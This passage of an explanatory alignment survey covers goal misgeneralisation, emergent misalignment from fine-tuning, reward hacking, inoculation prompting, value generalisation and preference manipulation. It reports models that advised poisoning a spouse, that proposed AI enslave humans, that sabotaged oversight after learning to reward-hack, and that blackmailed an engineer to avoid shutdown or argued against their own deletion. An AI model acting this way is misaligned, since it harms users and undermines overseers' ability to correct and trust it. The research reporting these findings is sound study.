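| Keys and chests | about 10% | 0.001% |

The right-hand column shows the smallest positive share the team tested, so the real limit may be lower. The other regret-based versions came in between, except in the corner game, where all of them succeeded at 1%. Agents that failed were still skilful, doing well in ordinary levels and scoring highly by the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones.

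Regret-based training took about twice as long because the program has to try out levels before choosing them, but the extra computing doesn't explain the whole gain. In the dish game, ordinary training succeeded at a share of 0.1% when the team ran it for longer. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based versions did after 200 million.

The exact thresholds aren't a reliable guide to other tasks, because the researchers deliberately made the proxy goal easier to learn in the dish game. They showed the agent the dish's position in six layers of its input and the cheese's position in only one. When they used one layer for each, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares.

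The exception was keys-and-chests with the rough estimate of regret, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is 0 although its real regret is about 2, so the adversary discards a level that the agent needs. ACCEL seems to have done worse than PLR because its edits let it follow the misleading estimates further. Even successful agents failed to reach the cheese in some positions.

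This weakness matters because nobody can calculate regret exactly for most real tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that doing so requires the optimal policy, which training is meant to find. It instead uses a score that favours levels the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This may suit an agent that is still acquiring skills. But an agent that ignores the cheese every time would never solve some distinguishing levels, so these would get a low score.

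Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret avoids having to estimate regret, but it works very badly because the adversary can pick mazes where the cheese is unreachable. For most training distributions in the corner game, about 80% of the adversary's stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels it started from. The agents learned so little that they failed in ordinary levels too.

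### When the levels or the rewards are missing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that engineers can train the agent in distinguishing levels once they have been identified, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

If no distinguishing level is available, the proxy-seeking policy has no regret for the adversary to find. PLR can't help in that case because it only replays levels it has already drawn. ACCEL succeeded even when the original distribution had no distinguishing levels, provided its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. But the researchers wrote those edits knowing that the cheese's position was the relevant feature. In a realistic task, the relevant feature might be impossible to vary in the simulator, or missing from it.

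Language models may widen the range of levels. *COvolve* (2026) uses them to generate both the environments and the policies in a two-player game. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a language model to identify situations where an agent is likely to fail, and then to supply preferences for training a reward model. This method addresses both assumptions, provided the language model's judgements match what the designers meant.

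Timing may matter as well as quantity. Brown and Young found that when two stages of training had goals with a shared feature, their maze agents put much less value on the feature that was new in the second stage. Reversing the stages could significantly change what the agents pursued. Adding distinguishing levels only at the end of training may therefore produce a different agent than mixing them in from the start.

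A wrong reward is more dangerous than a missing level because the adversary amplifies the error. If the carbon dioxide AI could tamper with its sensors, it would have high regret when it removed the gas without tampering, and the adversary would keep choosing that situation until the AI learned to tamper.

For some proxy goals, the two assumptions conflict. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator is always correct in training. Only situations that the evaluator judges wrongly can separate honesty from pleasing the evaluator, and in those situations the reward is also wrong if it comes from the same evaluator. Adding more training situations can't solve this problem without a better source of feedback, such as a person who can check the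 facts independently.

### Asking an expert

An agent that meets an unfamiliar situation after deployment could ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and colleagues let the standard CoinRun agent ask an expert for help. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places, and it chose the first agent's next move whenever asked.

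Under one rule, the agent asked the expert for help when its move probabilities showed high uncertainty. This improved the results even when requests were rare, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. A second rule, asking when a program detected an unusual observation, worked better, particularly when the program used the network's internal activity rather than the raw image. However, asking at random moments clearly beat the first rule and roughly matched the best version of the second, probably because some random requests come early in the level, when the expert can still prevent the mistake.

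To find out when the agent should ask, the researchers trained two further rules directly on the altered levels, which engineers normally couldn't do. A rule given the raw image had the agent ask in 11.4% of time-steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A rule given only the agent's internal activity had it ask in 6.1% of time-steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Both worked very well, but the second had evidently learned where jumps matter rather than where the coin was. The researchers suspect that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, no measure of the agent's uncertainty could reveal that the coin has moved.

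Experts' time is also expensive, but Trinh and colleagues didn't penalise their agent for asking for help. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) subtracted k × R̄ from the reward for each step on which the expert took over, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and k is between 0 and 1. When k is 1, an agent that always defers to the expert earns about nothing. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method was best in more than three. Asking at random, with a well-chosen frequency, again did surprisingly well. Their CoinRun test makes the levels harder instead of moving the coin, so it is better evidence about failing skills than about wrong goals.

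These experiments don't show whether an agent could ever stop needing the expert. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent must either keep asking constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, meaning a mistake it can't undo. But if the expert's way of acting is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the rate of asking can fall towards zero while the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the expert's.

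*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. If one untried action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever, an agent without help has no safe way to find out which is which. If it can ask an expert for help, its average reward can approach the expert's while it asks less and less often.

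The guarantee can take an extremely long time to become useful. If n numbers describe each situation and T is the number of time-steps, the bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about 4 million times as many when n is 10.

The proof also assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that what it learned in one carries over to similar ones. This can fail in CoinRun, where moving the coin changes only a few pixels and possibly nothing in the agent's internal activity. A level that calls for a different route can therefore look familiar by either measure.

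### Describing the task in words

Designers can also tell the agent what they want. In his master's thesis (2023), which Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite as a complementary approach, Giulio Starace trains agents with natural-language descriptions of their tasks. He argues that a reward is a coarse way to communicate because it is a single number. The sentence "get the coin" is much less ambiguous than a reward at the end of a CoinRun level.

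This works only if the agent already connects the words to the right things. If it learns the word "coin" only from levels where the coin is beside the wall, it could take the word to mean the wall. An agent that has learned the word from many other tasks, or from a large body of text, is more likely to understand the instruction.

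## How values trained into language models generalise

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which had learned nothing about coins or walls before its first game, a large language model has already learned a great deal when developers start training it to behave well. They first train it to predict text from a huge collection of documents (*pretraining*), and by the end it can imitate a nurse, a con artist or a comic-book villain. They then train it further on a much smaller set of examples (*fine-tuning*) so that it answers as a helpful and honest assistant would.

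The training examples are still ambiguous. A refusal to write a fake email from a bank, for instance, fits a rule against deceiving people, a rule against helping criminals and a rule against mentioning banks. But the model already represents dishonesty, crime and the kinds of people who engage in them, so a few thousand examples may mainly select among characters it can already play. Both good and bad conduct can then generalise from a few examples to many situations.

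### From insecure code to malice

Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI discovered this by accident in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that they were studying how much models know about their own behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. Nothing in the data marked the code as insecure. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, as expected, and rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100. It also rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100, which made the team curious about its other answers.

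The model refused to give a recipe for napalm, but it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had had enough of their husband. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it proposed that AI should enslave humans. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

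*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in the control experiments, where the training code was either secure or insecure but presented in the data as educational. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

Training on bad answers in other subjects misaligns a model at least as much as training on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice in the same fields did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment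 than absurdly wrong advice.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model became somewhat misaligned even when it was trained to profess harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

### A new character or a lost filter

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside the model for the cause of the misalignment. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler features, each corresponding to a direction in that activity. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then added each one to the activity of the original model, GPT-4o, and kept the 10 that had the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest of these was a "toxic persona" feature,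 which made GPT-4o misaligned when added and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted.

They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. Rewards carry much less information than thousands of written examples, yet malice still spread. This suggests that the model already contained something like a malicious character, which training only had to bring out. Some models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

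Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Adding one feature to an otherwise well-behaved model produced such answers 62% of the time, while features chosen at random from the same shortlist had almost no effect.

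Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the important features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Vetter and colleagues point out that every dataset known to cause this misalignment came from a language model, so it isn't clear how often ordinary human writing would cause it.

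*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, an online post, offers a rival explanation, that fine-tuning broke the later training that turns a text predictor into a polite chatbot, so the model went back to imitating people on the internet. The post describes a copy of the insecure-code model that was chattier than GPT-4o but not obviously evil. The copy said that as ruler of the world it would make kindness mandatory. When a user mentioned being Muslim, it replied as if it were Muslim too, and it left some questions unanswered. In a test of the explanation, GPT-4o judged the copy's answers much more likely than its own to have been written by a human.

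One of the original researchers replied that the important comparison was with the model trained on secure code, which had also become less coherent but had not become malicious. The post concedes this difficulty.

Wang and colleagues' results make the loss of a safety filter harder to defend as the whole explanation. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had learned to be a chatbot but had never been through safety training, so it had no safety filter to lose. Bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Vetter and colleagues found some support for both the filter account and the persona account, since fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm and manipulation and weakened those for refusal and for being an assistant. But the evidence favours the persona account, because adding a single feature to a model without this fine-tuning reproduces the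 effect.

### When cheating spreads

An AI that tampers with its carbon dioxide sensors is exploiting a reward that its designers specified wrongly. With language models, correcting the reward may not be enough, because learning to exploit one reward can also change how a model behaves in situations where the exploit isn't rewarded.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples of *reward hacking*, in which an assistant gets a high score without doing the task as intended, and the model gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking led to broad misalignment in the kind of training a company uses for its real models. In a study by Wang and colleagues, a model that learned to exploit the rewards on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned.

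These results differ on how far cheating spreads. Even limited spread is serious, because deception and sabotage make it harder for developers to discover that the reward was flawed.

### Is this goal misgeneralisation?

Emergent misalignment can look like goal misgeneralisation, in which a skilful system pursues a proxy goal. The goals "write code with security flaws" and "harm the user" lead to the same answers on coding requests, and to different answers only when the user asks about something else.

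Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a mathematical reason to expect such trouble. They use a result about Bayesian learning in which each solution u gets an approximate score of

ℓ(u) × n + λ(u) × log n,

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the average error and λ measures complexity. The lowest score wins. As in the compression account of simplicity bias, a simple, misaligned solution can therefore beat an aligned one that fits slightly better. Suppose that its λ is lower by 50 and its average error is higher by 0.01. It then stays ahead until there are about 54,500 examples. Ordinary training only roughly resembles Bayesian learning, so this shows how the problem could arise rather than how often it does.

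For a model that already represents malice, being malicious everywhere may well be simpler than being malicious only when writing code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They tried several learning schedules and found no strong case of one.

This strict reading has two problems. First, the insecure-code model's training data were bad. It learned from examples that no developer of a safe assistant would want it to follow, whereas the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from correct rewards. Second, the insecure-code model hardly pursues malice skilfully, because it gives malicious answers only a fifth of the time and decent ones otherwise.

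On the looser reading, the two phenomena are related because in both, training leaves open how far a lesson applies, and the system applies it in a way nobody wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes further and lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. That grouping is too loose, since goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking call for different remedies. The looser reading fits the insecure-code model better, while the strict reading is more plausible when the examples are good and the model learns the wrong lesson from them.

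### Predicting which values travel together

Training on good examples can have bad side effects. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that training models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them more sycophantic and less accurate. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers could predict such effects before training.

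They started with 211 principles from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They kept 66 that were concrete enough to test in a single exchange, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or not assuming malicious intent. They also needed examples of the opposite behaviour. Models refuse to write these for the most serious principles, such as not helping to build biological weapons, so the study doesn't cover those principles.

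Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on each value. In one method, the copy imitated 5,000 answers that followed the value. In the other, it learned from 4,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one that followed the value better. Existing data provided enough pairs for only 49 values, so the main comparison covers how training on each of these 49 affected all 66.

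To measure the effects, they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener who has read conflicting advice wants a plain yes or no about pruning some roses. A language model scored how far each response favoured a given value. Let a be a model's average score on value v₂ before training on value v₁, and a′ its score afterwards. The generalisation score is

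G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a.

Suppose a model scores 0.6 on honest feedback, and researchers then train it to be less preachy. If the score rises to 0.8, the training has closed half the gap to 1, so G is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If the score falls to 0.3, G is −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5. If it falls to 0, G is −1.

G averaged 0.26 to 0.42 for the trained value, depending on the model and method, so training closed roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the remaining gap. The side effects on other values were smaller but still considerable. In one of the eight combinations of model and method, the average size of G was 0.33 for the trained value and 0.18 for the others.

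The researchers then tried to predict G without using the trained copies. Methods based on the model's internal activity worked better than the obvious one, which is to compare the written descriptions of two values and predict a strong effect if they are similar. For example, the researchers had the model write answers for and against a value, averaged the activity for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other to get a *persona vector*. If two values have similar persona vectors, training on one should encourage the other.

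They judged each approach by its rank correlation with G, which is 1 if the predictions put all pairs of values in the right order and about 0 if they do no better than chance. The best approaches based on internal activity reached 0.45, while comparing written descriptions reached only 0.05. Two values can therefore have similar descriptions even if training on one has little effect on the other. No approach based on similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first.

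A correlation of 0.45 is useful but modest. If the figures were roughly normally distributed, predictions this accurate would put two randomly chosen pairs of values in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 52% for the descriptions. A developer could use them to decide which side effects to test for first, but not to skip the tests. Training a smaller model is a much better way to predict how a larger one will score. Within the same family and training method, the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.93. However, this requires a separate training run for every value, which prediction is supposed to avoid.

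The predictions also extend to whole lists of values. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 lists of six values, then inserted into the conversation an answer that violated the list, as if the model had given it. When the user asked to hear more, models trained on lists whose values had similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their values (a rank correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict this. Choosing values only for their similarity would be a mistake, however, because an assistant needs both honesty and tact, which often conflict.

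### Keeping an unwanted trait out

If developers know which trait they don't want, they can try to stop the model from learning it along with the useful part of the data. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, fine-tune the model as usual, and then remove the instruction before anyone uses the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried this by training a model on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. They put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example. When they tested the trained model without that instruction, it answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

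The instruction probably works by making the trait unsurprising. Training changes a model to reduce its errors, and learning to speak Spanish everywhere would correct few errors in a model that already expects Spanish. Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on an invented association like this worked only after the model had learned it.

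The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so the model trained on insecure code kept writing it. This also explains why the educational framing was harmless in the original experiment, since it gave the model an innocent reason for the flaws. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production training.

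But the trait may only be dormant. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment with the prompt "You write insecure code", which they hadn't used in training. Riché and colleagues found that even a prompt that negates the original instruction can revive the trait. Inoculation also fails if the model can't or won't show the trait on request. For example, models with safety training refused to produce hate speech when instructed to, so the instruction didn't protect them from learning it. In reinforcement learning, an instruction to cheat can also lead the model to try more ways of cheating.

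*Concept ablation* works on the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. Developers first find a direction v that represents the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they remove that direction from the activity h at each step. If v has length 1, the new activity is

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). They apply the same restriction when they calculate how to change the model, so training can't reduce the model's errors by relying on the concept and has to fit the examples another way. After training, they stop removing the direction.

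Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine experiments, measuring how well each kept a wanted trait and suppressed an unwanted one. Concept ablation did worse on average than inoculation prompting, but slightly better in three experiments where prompts couldn't bring out the unwanted trait. Their own method did best. It trains a small add-on to show the unwanted trait, attaches it during fine-tuning and then throws it away. The margins of error were wide, though, and no version was best at everything.

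All these methods need someone to identify the trait in advance, and developers would be unlikely to think of inoculating a model against malice before training it to like recorder solos. Repairing the model after training may be easier. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples.

### Training on reasons

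Another approach is to tell the model why the examples are good. A preference for a local cheese could come from thrift or from loyalty to local farmers, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't show which. Anthropic used cheese preferences to test a method called model spec midtraining, in which the model is trained before fine-tuning on documents that discuss the intended values and explain how they lead to particular behaviour. Researchers gave two models documents with different explanations, then fine-tuned both on identical cheese preferences. Each model then applied the value explained in its documents to subjects that weren't covered in training, including art, transport and political opinions.

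This resembles the problem of candidate goals, because the same examples fitted two values and the explanation determined which one the model learned. Unlike the person who picks between two reward functions in CoinRun, the developers specify the intended value before the model sees any examples.

Including reasons in training also seems to improve more serious conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a failure in which models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in a fictional scenario. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* gives the main figures. Training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included reduced it to 3%. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of advice to people with ethical dilemmas improved conduct as much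 as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. The result with the advice is more impressive because the advice looked so unlike the test.

Rules taught without reasons leave more room for reinterpretation. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes models that had learned only rules and used them to justify harm. For example, models that had been taught to avoid irreversible actions argued that their own deletion would be one. Whoever wrote that rule was presumably thinking of harm to people, but "irreversible action" also covers deleting a model. Explaining the values behind the rules worked better, as long as the guidance was more concrete than an instruction to behave like an ethical human. The midtraining study covered only one form of misalignment, and nobody had yet tested whether the benefits survive heavy reinforcement learning.

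Anthropic explains its reasoning in the constitution partly so that Claude can act well in situations the rules don't anticipate. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the purpose is good judgement in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

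The revision is so far a statement of aims. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet the new Spec and is exploring training methods that would help them absorb its principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a good objection, because if every plausible value recommends the same answer, the example can't show which value OpenAI meant. Similarly, another photograph of a wolf on snow can't show a classifier whether to go by the animal or the snow.

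## What preferences are and how they change

A system that is supposed to serve people needs to know what they prefer, and there are several ways to find out. Suppose Maya picks salad over cake at lunch. Her *revealed preference*, the one we infer from her choice, is for salad. Her *stated preference* is what she tells us when we ask, which might be that she likes cake better. Her *idealised preference* is the one she would have with full information, no pressure and enough time to reflect.

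These can all mislead. Choices depend on what people can get, and *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) notes that people may adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. Stated preferences depend on honesty and on the wording of the question. Franklin and colleagues' 2022 call for a science of preference reports that recommender systems have largely stopped using people's ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well than past behaviour does. That is a good reason to drop ratings if the aim is to predict clicks rather than to give people what they want.

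Using idealised preferences as a remedy requires somebody to choose the ideal conditions. Asking what Maya would want after an hour's quiet thought assumes that calm reflection reveals her true preferences, but some people feel that theirs emerge in emotional moments instead.

Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking something. This includes habits, emotional reactions and goals as well as considered choices. The broad definition is useful because a system might change Maya's habits without changing what she would say about food. But her habits and goals may conflict, so an instruction to satisfy her preferences must also specify which ones.

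### A salad-lover or an irrational cake-lover

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much an observer can learn about preferences from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants. The *planner* p turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, then a pair is compatible with it when

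p(R) = π.

At least three pairs are compatible with Maya's lunch.

| Explanation | Value of salad | Value of cake | How she chooses | What she picks | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational salad-lover | 1 | −1 | Takes the best option | salad | salad |
| Perfectly irrational cake-lover | −1 | 1 | Takes the worst option | salad | cake |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | Takes salad by reflex | salad | either |

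The cake-lover has the salad-lover's wants and planner, both reversed. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same.

Watching Maya for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. In the wolves and foxes example, by contrast, one labelled fox on snow eliminated two of the four rules. Asking Maya doesn't help either, because answering a question is also behaviour. A perfectly irrational cake-lover would give the answer that served her worst, so she would ask for salad.

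The general theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p maps R to π. This is true because p can ignore R and always produce π. Maya's choice of lunch is therefore compatible with her having any preferences at all.

In physics this kind of ambiguity would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post, points out that if two theories make exactly the same predictions, we can use either one to predict. But a helper has to decide what to bring Maya, and the explanations imply different choices. If it brings salad to a cake-lover, she gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, the expected loss is 1 whether she loves salad or cake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind, which is that whatever the helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

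### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

If Maya chooses salad over cake, "Maya likes salad" sounds like a much simpler explanation than "Maya likes cake and always chooses wrongly". Armstrong and Mindermann test this intuition by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second explanation needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first.

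Other explanations are probably simpler than the true one. One is that Maya wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for each action she takes and 0 for every other action. A program that already contains her policy needs only a few more instructions to produce either explanation. Running p on R produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and these empty explanations are close to the simplest possible.

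A realistic explanation has to include Maya's mistakes in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that includes this bias has to specify its size in each case. It also has to define which behaviour counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that, both between and within cultures. These details make the realistic explanation longer than the empty ones.

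This last step is supported by good arguments but has not been proved. The measure also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Even so, simplicity can't identify the true explanation, because the reversed one is about as short in any ordinary language.

An observer therefore needs a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observation alone, such as that people usually mean what they say about food. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The theorem shows that a system needs them too, but not that they are hard to find. Still, an assumption that is only roughly right can fail badly. A system that assumes mistakes are random, for example, will misread someone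 who makes the same mistake every night.

Examining a person's internal reasoning might also help us work out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and decides to call. She may want the money and infer from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and infer from his confidence that his hand is even better. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but we could tell which one she had if we could see whether her reasoning used the cards or Bob's manner. We would first have to know which parts of her reasoning represented the cards, a problem that researchers who interpret neural networks also face.

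### How preferences form

So far Maya's wants have stayed the same, but the ambiguity also makes it hard to tell when wants have changed. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another. We could say that the switch changed what the agent wants or that the agent always wanted to follow the switch, since its behaviour is the same either way.

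If we can identify preferences at all, we can ask what shapes them. Franklin and colleagues propose a framework with four parts: preference, behaviour, capability and choice architecture. Capability means a person's mental and physical skills. Choice architecture means the surroundings in which people act, including what is on offer, how much time they have and what other people do.

Suppose Maya's canteen moves the salads to the front of the counter. Several things could follow:

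- She takes salad more often, because surroundings influence behaviour.
- She comes to like it more, partly because she sees it every day and partly because she keeps eating it. Surroundings and behaviour both influence preference.
- She starts making salads at home and gets better at it, and people tend to prefer what they find easy. Behaviour builds capability, and capability influences preference.
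- The canteen notices the extra sales and adds another salad, so her behaviour changes her surroundings.

Preference influences behaviour in turn, which closes the loop. In the framework, it affects skills and surroundings only through behaviour.

If the framework is right, behaviour can't change for long without affecting preference. That would weaken a defence often given by people who design such changes, which is that they influence only behaviour and leave everyone free to choose. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, mention an experiment in which researchers secretly altered people's recorded answers, and many participants then changed their views to match the altered answers.

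A recommender system can produce the same loop without anyone intending it. It recommends popular songs, people hear them more often and come to like them, and the songs become more popular still. As tastes converge, users become easier to predict. Ashton and Franklin conclude that it becomes impossible to know whether the system is serving its users well or has made them easy to serve.

The framework is a reasonable overview, but Franklin and colleagues call it preliminary. It doesn't specify how strongly or quickly each influence acts, so we can't use it to predict whether moving the salads would change Maya's tastes within a week, or at all.

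### New information or a new taste

The framework leaves out a distinction that philosophers make between *derived* preferences, which depend on other preferences together with beliefs, and *fundamental* ones, which don't (Strohmaier and Messerli, *Preference Change*). If Maya switches from cake to salad because she learns that the cake contains something she is allergic to, only a derived preference has changed, since she wanted to stay healthy all along. If she simply stops enjoying cake, the change is fundamental.

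One of their examples shows how similar the two can look. A student values a successful university application at 20, an unsuccessful one at −10 because of the wasted effort, and not applying at 0. If the chance of success is 40%, the expected value of applying is

0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2,

so the student should apply. Now suppose the student learns that the chance is only 30%. The expected value falls to −1, and the student no longer wants to apply. But the same thing would happen if the chance stayed at 40% and the student came to care less about university, valuing success at 10. The expected value would then be −2. An observer would see the same change of mind in both cases, although only the second involves a change in what the student values.

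Some economists have argued that fundamental preferences never change. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker explained heroin addiction as a constant taste for euphoria, which becomes harder to produce the more of it someone has consumed. They explained fashion as a constant desire for social distinction, which requires new clothes every few years. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that being able to build such a model is not a reason to accept it. This seems right, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows how easily one set of wants can be made to fit almost any behaviour.

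New information can also cause a fundamental change in preferences. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all desire for company after a letter brings news of a death, though nothing in the letter is a reason to dislike parties. A paper by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, also titled *Preference Change*, offers a formal model in which preferences can change without any identifiable change in belief, or because an unforeseen possibility comes to light.

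Some people choose experiences that will change them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, someone deciding whether to have a child doesn't know what parenthood will be like, and parenthood will also change how they value things. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can make such a decision rationally in the usual way. Villiger (2024) adds that the person must decide whether to go by their past, present or future preferences, and probably doesn't know the future ones. A system that helped with the decision would also have to choose which of these preferences to go by.

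### Permissible change and manipulation

Since preferences will change anyway, a rule against ever influencing them wouldn't work. Franklin and colleagues instead use two further kinds of preference to decide which changes are acceptable. One is the meta-preference, as when someone has sexist instincts and wishes they didn't. The other is the *preference-change preference*, which is about how preferences form or change. For example, Maya might be happy to give up cake but object to an app that tricked her into it.

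The two can come apart, as these invented cases show.

| What happens to Maya | Does she want the new preference? | Does she accept the process? |
|---|---|---|
| She takes a cookery course and comes to love salad | yes | yes |
| An app secretly edits photos of cake until it disgusts her | yes | no |
| A friend openly argues for cake and wins her over, though she wishes she liked it less | no | yes |
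| A game rewards her with sweets until she craves them | no | no |

The cookery course is clearly permissible. The app is manipulative even though Maya likes the result. The friend hasn't manipulated her, but a system that gave weight to her meta-preferences would not have made the same argument.

Franklin and colleagues take their account of manipulation from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They also cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to hidden influences because they prevent people from correctly understanding why they have a preference. Franklin and colleagues want influences to serve the interests of the person being influenced rather than the designer's, and to help that person towards their own goals.

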